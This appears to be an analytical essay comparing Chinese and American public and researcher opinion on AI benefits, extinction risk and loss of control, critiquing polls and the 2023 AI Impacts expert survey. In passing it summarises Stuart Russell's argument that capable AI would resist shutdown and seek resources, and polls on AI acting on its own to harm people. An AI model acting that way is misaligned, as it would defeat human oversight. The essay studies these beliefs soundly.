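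Asterisk questions whether the polls measure optimism at all, and suggests that the answers partly reflect fear of being left behind. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million workers in China's state sector had lost their jobs, while the southern coast grew rich. Officials described the change as inevitable, and many people concluded that their only choice was to adapt. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the result a "last bus" mentality, in which people rush to catch each new trend because missing it could mean missing everything. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses. In 2026 thousands lined up to have engineers install an AI agent called OpenClaw on their phones, despite official warnings about its security. Someone with this mentality might say that AI has more benefits than drawbacks because they think nobody can do without it, as a parent in 2001 might have thought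 about learning English.

Edelman came close to testing this when it asked whether people felt that generative AI was "being forced upon me whether I want it or not". Among respondents who trust AI, 85% in China agreed, compared with 48% in the United States. Because 87% of the Chinese sample trusted AI, about three in four Chinese respondents both trusted it and felt that generative AI was being forced on them.

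People who tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them would also produce this result. A question that offers two opposite statements is much less vulnerable to that habit, and on the one about falling behind, only 26% of Chinese respondents expected to lose out. This counts against the simplest version of Asterisk's argument, in which a frightened public pretends to be cheerful. It is compatible with a subtler version, in which people feel they must keep up with AI and are fairly confident that they are doing so.

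A pollster could separate enthusiasm for AI from fear of missing out by asking people whether they would like AI to develop more slowly if every other person and country slowed down too. People who adopted AI only because they feared missing out would presumably say yes, and real enthusiasts would say no.

Visible benefits and confidence in institutions are the best-supported explanations for Chinese optimism, but the evidence is correlational. The surveys cannot show how much Chinese opinion would change if, for example, people used AI less or trusted the safeguards less.

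### What optimism shows about catastrophe

People can tell Ipsos that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks and still fear an AI catastrophe. Suppose a woman in Chengdu thinks there is a 90% chance that AI will make her life much better and a 10% chance that it will eventually kill everyone. When Ipsos asks about benefits and drawbacks, she thinks of the translation app on her phone and agrees. Her neighbor, who puts the chance of extinction at zero, gives the same answer, although most people who write about AI risk would consider a 10% chance too high to ignore.

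The Ipsos question is about products that people can buy now, while fears of extinction and loss of control are mostly about future systems. Even if a question asked about the future, people would probably answer based on the outcome they think is most likely, and a catastrophe can be unlikely but still worth a great deal of effort to prevent.

Chinese survey data show that optimism and concern about AI coexist. In the Melbourne study, 67% of Chinese respondents were concerned about negative outcomes from AI, but only 10% thought the risks outweighed the benefits. At least 57% were therefore concerned about AI but did not think its risks outweighed its benefits.

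Ipsos allows a similar check because it asks about excitement and nervousness separately. Pew's respondents have to say which feeling is stronger, or that the two are equal, but Ipsos's can agree that AI products make them both excited and nervous. Ipsos reports that in 2026 the two feelings were nearly equally common worldwide and that the same people often had both. In the 2025 data, China and Indonesia had the highest levels of excitement, and fewer than half of their respondents were nervous. That could still be many people. If 40% of Chinese respondents were nervous, for example, and 85% thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, then at least 25% held both views.

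However, nervousness about AI is a poor measure of fear of catastrophe. Gillespie and colleagues list harms including job loss, misinformation, invasion of privacy and the loss of human contact, but not extinction or loss of control. In the Chinese survey that Wei cites, the most common worry was that overusing AI would weaken people's own abilities (46% of respondents).

American polls suggest that at least some people are optimistic about AI and also worry that it could threaten human survival. Roser cites a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026 in which 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned about that threat. In a Quinnipiac poll that March, 34% expected AI to do more good than harm. If opinion did not change between the polls, at least 7% of Americans held both views. Sampling error alone is unlikely to account for that minimum, and the real overlap is probably much larger. It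 would be about 25% if optimists were as likely as everyone else to be concerned.

In Edelman's survey, 54% of Chinese respondents said they were enthusiastic about the growing use of AI. People who expected AI to destroy humanity within a few years would be unlikely to say this, so belief in near-certain, imminent disaster is probably rare in China. But the respondents' enthusiasm is much weaker evidence about whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or 10%, and that difference could matter a great deal to whether they would support a costly halt to AI development.

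## Public beliefs about extinction and loss of control

In polls taken between October 2025 and September 2026, the share of Americans who feared or expected that AI would destroy humanity ranged from 27% to 73%. Differences in wording and timing probably explain most of the spread. The main Chinese evidence on extinction is Corvino and Li's April 2024 survey of 1,028 students, in which 17% agreed that AI could threaten the human race. The students look much less afraid than Americans, but the gap shrinks a good deal after allowing for the unusual sample and the different question.

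### American polls on extinction

YouGov has the longest record, having asked Americans since April 2023 how concerned they are that AI will end the human race. In the first poll, 19% of adults were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46% (YouGov, *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 2023). The total fell to 43% in November 2023 and 36% in late 2024, according to the trade site MarketingProfs. YouGov (2025) found that concern rose between March and June 2025. In spring 2026, YouGov found 45% concerned, close to the 46% of three years before.

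Chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise since 2024. If both polls had a margin of error of 3.8 points, as the 2026 poll did, the 95% interval for the increase would run from about 4 to 14 points. Concern in 2026 was no higher than in 2023, which is more surprising because AI systems had become far more capable. Concern may follow the news more closely than it follows the technology. The first YouGov poll came less than two weeks after Elon Musk and other well-known figures called in an open letter for laboratories to pause work on large AI systems for six months.

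The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. The extinction question was the last of three in 2023, but in 2026 it came after at least 29 others, including one in which each respondent rated 10 possible harms from AI, such as deepfakes and weapons.

Opinion can also shift within groups while the total stays stable. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, YouGov found that the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was little changed among conservatives, at 44%.

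The highest recent figure comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026, in which 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That total of 73% is 28 points above YouGov's figure from the spring. Some of the difference must come from the wording, since a person can believe that AI could potentially threaten survival without believing that it will end the human race. The answer options also matter, as 18% of YouGov's respondents were not sure, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's gave no opinion. Among people who gave an opinion, 54% were concerned in YouGov's poll and 74% in Quinnipiac's, so the undecided account for roughly 8 of the 28 points.

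The news had also changed. Earlier in September, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly resigned. Days later, SmarterArticles reports, a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company estimated a more than one in ten chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years. Some of the concern Quinnipiac measured may therefore fade.

Results vary just as much among polls on the likelihood of extinction. In the Yahoo News poll of October 2025, 53% of adults thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. In June 2026, 27% of registered voters in the poll that Jain describes thought AI was likely to cause extinction. Registered voters differ from adults as a whole, and respondents might have taken "destroy humanity" to include the ruin of civilization as well as the death of everyone, but neither difference obviously explains the 26-point gap.

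Far fewer people say AI is likely to cause human extinction when a poll sets a deadline. In April 2023, a YouGov poll of about 1,000 adults set no time limit, and 44% thought extinction from AI was very or somewhat likely. Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults a similar question that month, but specified the next 10 years or the next 50. Only 9% thought extinction was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. Many of the 44% in YouGov's poll may have been thinking of the distant future.

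| Date | Source | Respondents | Belief or concern | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | YouGov | 20,810 adults | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| April 2023 | YouGov | About 1,000 adults | Extinction by AI is likely, with no time limit | 44% |
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | 2,444 adults | Extinction by AI is at least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% |
| November 2023 | YouGov | 1,989 adults | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 43% |
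| November–December 2024 | YouGov, in MarketingProfs | 1,110 adults | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 36% |
| October 2025 | Yahoo News, in SmarterArticles | 1,770 adults | AI is likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| March–April 2026 | YouGov | 1,099 adult citizens | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
| May–June 2026 | The Argument, in Jain | 3,008 registered voters | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
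| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Adults | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

### How firmly do Americans hold these beliefs?

In the Yahoo News poll, Android Central reports, 61% of American respondents thought it likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence", and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. At least 24% must therefore have called both outcomes likely. These answers are hard to reconcile but not strictly contradictory, because people could lose control of a system that is no smarter than they are, as they sometimes do with a computer virus. Some respondents may also have used "somewhat likely" for anything they could imagine happening. Either way, the percentages are weak evidence of the probabilities people have in mind.

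Another pair of YouGov results is odd in a similar way. YouGov found 41% concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, slightly fewer than the 45% concerned about AI in its spring poll. The four-point difference could be chance, but the figure for technology should be clearly higher, since it ought to include everyone concerned about AI as well as people who fear nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. Naming AI seems to remind people of a danger they don't think of when asked about technology in general.

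Rethink Priorities pointed out that "concerned" could refer to probability, severity or anxiety. To measure anxiety alone, it asked how much people worried in daily life about AI's negative effects, and 72% worried only a little or not at all. In the group's larger 2025 survey, the corresponding share was 56%, so worry may have grown, though most people still reported little.

Rethink Priorities also tested whether people were hiding their views by asking respondents to guess what percentage of Americans thought extinction within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The theory is that people who won't admit to an embarrassing opinion may still attribute it to others. The median guess was 13% and the average was 18%, compared with the 9% who expressed that belief themselves. Americans may be slightly understating their fear, or they may overestimate how afraid other people are.

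### The survey of students in Beijing

Corvino and Li surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University on April 18–20, 2024. They recruited through "Treehole" (树洞), a pair of online platforms that only current students of each university can use. Respondents gave their WeChat IDs to receive a random payment of 3 to 20 yuan ($0.42 to $2.80). The researchers also asked for each respondent's university and checked IP addresses to exclude outsiders, bots and repeat answers.

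About 60% of the respondents were men. Neither university publishes its gender ratio, but Corvino and Li estimated from departmental announcements and similar sources that men made up about the same share of all students, so they did not weight the answers. If the respondents were a random sample of students, the margin of error on the extinction question would be a little over 2 points. But they were volunteers, and Corvino and Li could not compare them with the students who ignored the invitation.

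The researchers modeled their questions on American polls, especially the one by Rethink Priorities, and translated them into Chinese. Some terms had no natural Chinese equivalent, so they replaced "transformative AI", for example, with the more familiar "frontier AI" (前沿人工智能). They tried to frame each question so that a person would give the same answer in either language.

On extinction, 17.3% of students agreed or strongly agreed that AI could threaten the existence of the human race, 19.0% were neutral or uncertain, and 63.7% disagreed or strongly disagreed. Corvino and Li give the question as "How worried are you" that AI could eventually pose such a threat, but they report the answers as agreement and disagreement, so it is unclear whether students who disagreed thought the threat was unreal or were just not worried about it.

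The students also answered questions about regulation, a pause in AI development and cooperation with the United States. Extinction was probably one of the less politically sensitive topics, although giving a WeChat ID may have made some students more careful in all their answers.

### Are the students less afraid than Americans?

Corvino and Li based their extinction question on the April 2023 YouGov poll, in which 17% of Americans thought extinction by AI was very likely and 27% thought it was somewhat likely. Taken at face value, the results show that 17% of the students and 44% of the Americans believed in the danger.

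Counting every neutral student as worried would not close this gap, because the students' total would be 17.3% + 19.0% = 36.3%, still below the Americans' 44%. The 44% excludes Americans who were unsure, so counting any of them as worried would only widen the gap. Sampling error is also an unlikely explanation. If both samples were random, and weighting reduced the precision of YouGov's poll about as much as it did in 2026, the 95% interval for the remaining 7.7-point difference would run from about 3 to 13 points.

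This calculation assumes that agreeing with Corvino and Li's statement is equivalent to calling extinction likely, which is doubtful. A student who thought extinction somewhat likely in the distant future but didn't worry about it might well have disagreed. Only about 12% of the students who disagreed would need to have held this view to raise the maximum from 36% to 44%, but nobody knows how many did. On the other hand, the Chinese wording could have increased agreement, because it is easier to agree that AI could threaten humanity than that it will cause extinction.

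The date of the American poll matters even more, because YouGov ran it a year before the student survey, soon after the open letter, when concern was unusually high. YouGov's question about concern is also closer to "How worried are you" than its question about likelihood is. American concern was 43% five months before the student survey and 36% seven months after it. The students' maximum of 36.3% is lower than the first figure but not the second.

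Counting every neutral student as worried would be extreme, though. If half of them would have leaned toward worry without a middle option, the students' total would be about 27%, 9 points below the lowest American figure. The students were probably less afraid of extinction than American adults at the time, but the gap could plausibly be anywhere from a few points to more than 20.

Corvino and Li copied the Rethink Priorities question about worry in daily life, and 31% of the students reported concern about AI's effects. In the American survey a year earlier, 28% worried at least a fair amount. The 3-point gap could be chance, and the two scales differ, since 20% of the students were neutral or uncertain. Still, these answers give no reason to think that the students worried less about AI from day to day than the Americans did, even though far fewer of them believed in extinction.

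### Elite students and ordinary adults

Comparing students at China's two most selective universities with all American adults mixes the effect of nationality with the effect of being an elite student. A survey of elite American students helps separate the two effects.

*Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 326 undergraduates in the same month as the Beijing survey and kept the 273 who passed a reading comprehension check. About 40% of those 273 agreed that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

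The Beijing students may therefore have been less afraid because they were elite students, not because of their country. Agreement among Harvard students was 30 points lower than among voters, or about four-sevenths of the voters' figure. As a rough estimate, if belief in extinction differed by the same number of points, the American figure of 44% would correspond to 14% among elite American students. If it differed by the same ratio, it would correspond to 25%. The 17% in Beijing falls within that range.

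This calculation proves very little on its own. The statement is about priorities, so a student could agree with it while thinking extinction unlikely, or disagree while thinking extinction likely but other problems more urgent. The Harvard researchers offered a neutral option, which lowers agreement compared with a forced choice. The Harvard figure also has a margin of error of about 6 points, and the two American polls were nine months apart.

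Other American results suggest that education does reduce fear. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 18% of college graduates and 26% of other adults said they were scared about advances in AI. Graduates were also more likely to expect AI to affect society positively (42%, compared with 25% of other adults).

Younger people and people who know more about AI seem more likely to fear extinction. Rethink Priorities found that older Americans were less likely to think extinction by AI at all likely. In late 2024, according to MarketingProfs, 49% of respondents who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents. At Harvard, students who had taken a computer science class on AI were more likely to agree with the extinction statement. Computer science students were overrepresented in the sample, and without them agreement would probably have been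 a little lower than 40%.

The pattern may differ in Beijing. Corvino and Li found that Tsinghua students, who reported more familiarity with AI, were less likely than Peking University students to believe that AI would eventually surpass human intelligence. This is a reason not to assume that technical education affects opinion the same way in both countries, but the question was about capability, so the result doesn't show that knowledge makes Chinese students less afraid of extinction.

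People who volunteer for a survey can differ from those who don't by far more than Harvard students differ from voters. Before a March 2026 Harvard talk about a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, 93% of 89 audience members agreed with the same extinction statement. The students on Treehole were paid to take their survey, so they had less reason to select themselves by opinion. Their answers could still be biased, in an unknown direction.

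A better comparison would ask students at Harvard or Stanford and students at Tsinghua the same question in the same month, with the same answer scale, and then ask the general public in both countries. This would separate the effects of nationality and elite education on belief.

### Why AI came last among causes of extinction

Corvino and Li also asked students to rank the most likely causes of human extinction. Misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, received the fewest first-place votes and the lowest total score, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics.

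Americans gave nearly the same answer a year earlier. When Rethink Priorities asked them to choose the most likely cause of extinction, 42% chose nuclear war, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI. Climate change and an asteroid impact also came ahead of AI. This is the closest match between the two countries on any question about extinction, but it is weak evidence that they fear AI equally.

A ranking of extinction risks doesn't show how likely people think each one is. A student who puts the chance of extinction this century at 8% from nuclear war, 7% from climate change, 6% from a pandemic, 5% from a natural disaster and 4% from AI would rank AI last. So would a student who puts every one of these chances a thousand times lower. But the first student thinks there is a 4% chance that AI will kill everyone, which most people would consider alarming.

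AI's rank also depends on which other causes a survey lists. In August 2025, YouGov asked Americans to pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a longer list. Nuclear war led with 55%, followed by climate change at 34%, a pandemic at 26%, an asteroid or meteor at 22%, and robots or AI at 16%. AI came fifth of eleven named causes, ahead of volcanoes, a religious apocalypse and the death of the bees, but it was still last among the five causes that Rethink Priorities had listed in 2023.

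The political divide in that poll illustrates the effect of competition between options. Only 12% of Democrats chose AI, compared with 18% of Republicans. But 56% of Democrats chose climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, which left Democrats with fewer picks for anything else. A year later, when YouGov asked about AI alone, liberals were far more concerned than conservatives. Opinion may have shifted in between, but the same beliefs could also produce opposite results under the two question formats.

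Americans under 30, the group closest in age to the Beijing students, ranked AI higher than the students did. Among them, 21% chose AI, about the same as the 20% who chose a pandemic and more than the 13% who chose an asteroid. Only 293 people were in this group, so the order below climate change is uncertain. The students' list also combined asteroids and volcanoes as "natural disaster", an option that might have beaten AI among young Americans too. The American poll came 16 months later, so the difference could be due to nationality or timing.

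The students also ranked risks from AI itself by how much each concerned them, and 27% put surveillance or loss of privacy first. Existential risk had the second most first-place votes, ahead of misinformation and wealth inequality, and came third when Corvino and Li combined all the rankings. Many students evidently thought extinction by AI was unlikely but still considered it one of the technology's most serious risks.

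Harvard students mentioned extinction much less often when they answered in their own words. Researchers asked for their biggest concerns about generative AI and sorted the replies by topic. Job loss appeared 44 times, misuse 13 times and extinction 9 times. Many people who would not have mentioned extinction themselves consider it when a survey includes it in a prepared list or asks whether they agree with a statement about it.

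### Loss of control

In the Yahoo News poll, which asked the same Americans about both, more people feared loss of control than extinction. That makes sense, because people could lose control of an AI system and survive. The most recent polls suggest that fear of losing control remains widespread. In September 2026, CBS News found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. When Quinnipiac asked that month which danger concerned people more, 33% chose autonomous AI agents and 52% chose humans using AI to do harm.

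Broader wording produces much higher numbers. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 80% were concerned about "a decline of human oversight in decision-making", including 57% who were very concerned. This wording covers much more than the loss of control that scientists warn about. For example, it would include a bank letting software reject loan applications unchecked, even though its managers could switch the software off at any time.

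The most direct figure for China comes from a poll that the news outlet The Paper ran in early March 2024. According to *The State of AI Safety in China*, 63% of respondents agreed that the continued development of AI might lead to loss of control. The American figure from October 2025 is also 63%, but the match does not show that the two publics were equally afraid. Americans had to call the outcome likely, whereas The Paper's respondents had to agree only that it might happen. Someone who put the chance at 5% could reasonably agree with The Paper's statement but would probably not call the outcome likely.

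The Paper did not define "loss of control," so some respondents may have pictured machines resisting human orders, while others may have thought of companies breaking the rules or rumors spreading faster than censors can remove them. The Paper also didn't ask whether the danger outweighed AI's benefits, so the result is compatible with strong support for building AI faster.

The Paper's respondents were mostly young, which adds more uncertainty. Suppose exactly two-thirds were under 35, and 70% of them agreed, compared with 49% of older respondents. The overall result would be 63%, but the same opinions would produce 56% in a population where only a third of people were under 35. If instead 56% of the young and 77% of older respondents agreed, the poll would still have shown 63%, but the population figure would be 70%. Without a breakdown by age, there is no way to tell which correction is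 right.

The Tsinghua center's 2025 survey isn't comparable to the American figure either, because a respondent could consider uncontrolled AI a grave threat to China and still think it unlikely.

How much people fear losing control may also depend on whether and when they expect AI to surpass them. Half of the Beijing students agreed that AI would eventually be more intelligent than humans, and about a third disagreed. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 54% of Americans thought that AI already was, or was likely to become, more intelligent than people. These figures are close, but Rethink Priorities found 67% of Americans in 2023 when it asked whether this was at least moderately likely. Here too, question wording changes the American figure by more than the apparent difference between the countries.

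In a 2023 survey, the Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing research organization led by the scientist Zeng Yi, asked young and middle-aged Chinese students and scholars in AI-related fields about "strong AI" (强人工智能), a term that covers both human-level AI and superintelligence. Corvino and Li report that 76% thought it could be achieved. Most did not expect it before 2050, and around 90% thought it would appear only after 2120. Since only 76% thought it possible, the 90% presumably either counts only those people or includes some who answered "never".

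People who expect strong AI only in the distant future could agree that humanity might one day lose control of AI and still feel no urgency about preventing it. American polls that set no time limit have the same weakness. The Chinese respondents worked or studied in the field and answered in spring 2023, before three more years of rapid progress, so many of them may now expect strong AI much sooner. If so, their belief that control could be lost would be a more pressing fear now than it was then.

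## What AI researchers and other experts expect

The most detailed evidence on what experts think about AI catastrophe comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Half of them put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly bad, at 5% or more. Researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia gave higher estimates than those who had studied in North America or Europe. This difference isn't enough to conclude that Chinese researchers are more afraid than American ones, and nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of experts in China.

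### The 2023 survey

AI Impacts ran the survey in October 2023. Its staff identified about 21,800 people who had published the year before at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and found working email addresses for 18,459 of them. They offered everyone $50 and said only that the survey was about the future of AI progress, to avoid especially attracting worried researchers. Fifteen percent of the people they reached replied.

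In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked each respondent one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. Almost all respondents also answered a broader question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that such machines would one day exist and divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

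| What respondents estimated | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI causes it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| High-level machine intelligence turns out extremely badly | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

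The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. According to the preprint of the same paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), the middle half of the answers to the first question spanned 19 percentage points, so a quarter of the respondents must have put the chance at 19% or more.

The second question drew the highest answers, even though losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction and so can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. The mean was 3.2 points higher than for extinction by any route, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 6 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The same thing happened in the 2022 round. Different people answered each question, so no one gave contradictory answers. Perhaps naming a route to disaster makes it easier to imagine, just as naming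 AI seemed to remind Americans of a danger they overlooked when YouGov asked about technology in general.

A time limit made less difference to researchers' answers than to the American public's. Their mean estimate was 14.4% for the next 100 years and 16.2% with no limit, a gap small enough to be chance. Researchers who expect a catastrophe therefore seem mostly to expect it within a century.

On the broader question, 68% of the researchers surveyed thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, so about a third of all respondents held both views.

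Respondents also read an argument about loss of control by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who holds that a very capable system would pursue exactly the goal people gave it, with results they did not want, and would try to keep itself running and acquire resources to achieve that goal. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 54% thought this pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But only 31% thought it more valuable to work on than other problems in AI, and 30% thought it less valuable. Respondents also judged how likely it was that some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. The median respondent considered only one of them, taking actions to gain power, less likely than not.

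These answers are now three years old. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 and later promised the results "soon". In March 2026 the creator of a Manifold prediction market about the outcome, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), was still waiting for them, so the 2023 figures appear to be the latest available. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. But AI has since advanced much faster than the respondents expected, particularly in mathematics, and many of them may have changed their minds about the danger.

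### Are researchers from Asia more afraid?

On the extinction questions, the median answer was 10% among respondents who took their first degree in Asia and 5% among those who took it in North America or Europe. Answers to the broader question give a different impression.

| Median answer | First degree in Asia | First degree in North America |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | 5% |
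| High-level machine intelligence is extremely good | 15% | 10% |
| It is good on balance | 30% | 25% |
| It is more or less neutral | 20% | 20% |
| It is bad on balance | 10% | 15% |
| It is extremely bad | 5% | 5% |

On this second set of answers, the Asian graduates look like the more hopeful group and no more afraid of the worst outcome.

One reason not to make much of the 10% is that people tend to choose round numbers when estimating small probabilities, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when few people change their answers. In the full sample, 47% of respondents gave at least 10% on the first extinction question, and the median was 5%. On the second, 51% did, and the median was 10%. A difference of a few percentage points in the share of researchers who answer at least 10% could therefore make one region look twice as worried as another.

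A difference of that size could also be chance. Among respondents to a separate question about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, 39% had a first degree from Asia and 26% had one from North America. If the proportions were similar on the extinction questions, about 1,000 people with Asian degrees and 700 with North American ones answered them. With groups of that size, the shares who put the risk at 10% or more could easily differ by up to 5 points by chance. The actual gap may be larger, but the medians alone aren't enough to tell.

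The format of the broader question may also have hidden some of the fear. It asked respondents to assume that machines will outperform people at everything, which should make extinction seem more likely if it has any effect. Yet the mean probability given to the worst outcome was 9% across the whole sample, compared with 16.2% on the first extinction question. Having to divide 100% among five outcomes probably leaves less for the worst one. The extinction questions also mention "disempowerment", which some people might have classed as "bad on balance" in the broader question. Either effect could conceal a real regional difference. The safest reading is that respondents who had studied in Asia were more hopeful about AI and about as afraid of extinction, or somewhat more so.

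None of this is a finding about China, because Asia also includes India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Iran. Suppose half of the Asian graduates had studied in China, and 45% of that half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction, compared with 59% of the other half. Then 52% of all the Asian graduates would have given at least 10%, and the median for Asia could be 10% even though the median for China was lower.

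Some evidence suggests that researchers educated in Asia and those working in China differ in when they expect advanced AI. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than other respondents. But in a 2023 Beijing survey by the Center for Long-Term AI, most of the Chinese students and scholars did not expect strong AI before 2050. The surveys used different definitions and samples, so this comparison is rough, but "Asia" is probably a poor stand-in for people working in China.

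The survey also recorded where respondents had studied for their first degree, which may be far from where they work. Someone who studied at Tsinghua and now works in California would count as Asian, while someone who grew up in Shanghai, studied in Boston and now works at a laboratory in Beijing would count as North American. The opinions that matter for a possible agreement to halt AI development are presumably those of researchers working in China. Researchers who leave China may also differ from those who stay, for example because they hear more of the American debate about extinction.

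Descriptions of the survey confuse being in Asia with having studied there. Grace and colleagues report that "people in Asia" were 84% as likely to respond as the average person they contacted, whereas AI Impacts applies the same figure to people who did undergraduate study in Asia. If AI Impacts is right and people who studied in Asia really are more worried, the survey slightly understates how worried researchers are overall.

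Anyone can download the anonymized answers, and *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announces Tom Adamczewski's open-source code for analyzing them. Researchers could compare the full range of answers from each region to see whether the jump from 5% to 10% reflects a small or large difference. They could also check whether the difference appears on all three extinction questions, and whether it persists among people who have thought equally hard about AI.

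If the data file lists only respondents' regions, no reanalysis could isolate China. If it lists the country of each respondent's first degree, a researcher could separate graduates of Chinese universities from other Asian graduates, but not people who work in China from those who have left. The payment service detected each participant's country from their internet address, but publishing that alongside the answers might let someone identify respondents, since a few details are often enough to single out a published scientist.

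### Does the survey exaggerate the danger?

Several researchers have criticized the AI Impacts survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that many of them assumed the viewpoint of people who fear extinction, and that some required respondents to suppose that high-level machine intelligence would exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part because the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without saying how it would happen. Others pointed out that AI Impacts receives money from effective altruists, whose movement tries to do as much good as possible and has made AI catastrophe one of its main concerns.

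Dietterich's objection to the assumption about future machines applies to the broader question, but the three extinction questions don't make that assumption, and they produced the higher numbers. Van Erven's objection is harder to answer. None of the three questions describes what the AI could do or how people would die, though the second mentions loss of control and the third sets a time limit. Two researchers who both answered 5% might have had different events in mind. AI Impacts concedes a version of this point. Some respondents mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their written comments, and the survey can't show how the 5% divides between the chance that everyone dies and the chance that people survive without power.

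Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues that rough guesses are still useful. People have often assumed that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction, and the survey shows that this is false. Grace adds that governments can't avoid guessing, since any decision to speed up or regulate a technology depends on a guess about what it will do. Dietterich would prefer to fund careful analysis of each risk. These positions are compatible, because the guesses of thousands of researchers are a good reason to fund that analysis, even though they can't replace it.

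The other main dispute is about who replied. Of the people who opened the survey, 15% left without answering anything, and Dietterich's case is evidence that some refused because of its questions. But 95% of those who started answering finished. Grace calculates that the medians would still be 5% even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction question was among the least worried.

That calculation covers only the people who began the survey, but the 85% who never replied matter far more. On the broader question, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. If fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would have said the same, a gap of about 9 points, the median for everyone AI Impacts contacted would fall below 5%.

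Grace has some evidence that respondents and non-respondents don't differ by more than this. Only 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and among those who had thought about them little or very little, the median chance of extinction was still 5%. People with no special interest in the subject were presumably unlikely to have replied because of their opinions. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, suggested that busy senior people would be less likely to reply, and researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as others. But 59% of the highly cited researchers who did respond gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, about the same share as among other respondents. Among respondents who had worked in their field for more than 20 years, the share was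 48%, so Mitchell may be partly right about the effect of experience.

It is less clear how much worry increases as people think more about the issue. In one table in the article by Grace and colleagues, 71% of those who had thought a lot about it gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. In another, the median for people who had thought more was 5%. These figures can't both be right if they describe the same group, since a median of 5% means that at least half the group answered 5% or less. The extinction questions show a smaller difference, with a median of 9% among those who had thought more and 5% among the rest. Even that difference may exist because worried people think more about the subject.

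In a separate 2019 survey, which Grace and colleagues also discuss, 524 researchers who had published at two of the same conferences gave a median probability of 2% for an "extremely bad" outcome. The median was 5% in AI Impacts' surveys both before and after that. Neither figure is negligible for an event that could kill everyone, but the gap suggests that the 5% is not precise.

### Why only 3% named extinction as their main worry

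A second large survey seems to contradict the first. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 4,260 researchers who took part in the summer of 2024. The team at University College London asked them to answer the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words, rather than to give probabilities. Only 3% named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%).

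The two results are compatible because the surveys measured different things. A researcher could put the chance of extinction this century at 10% and be almost certain that AI will spread false stories before the next election. Asked for one worry, that researcher might well say misinformation, and the London team would have no record of the 10%. If both surveys had reached the same people, at least 44% of them would have given extinction a chance of 10% or more but named something else as their main worry.

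The question format also affects the answers, as it did at Harvard, where many students agreed that extinction risk should be a priority but few raised it in their own words. Some people may answer a closed question with 5% because it sounds small, while an open question that allows only one answer leaves out every worry except the first. The closed question probably overstates how much researchers think about extinction, and the open one greatly understates how many consider it possible.

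Misinformation was also the most common worry when AI Impacts asked its respondents about 11 scenarios, with 86% saying that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Extinction is therefore not most researchers' main concern in either survey, but the results differ on whether it is still important.

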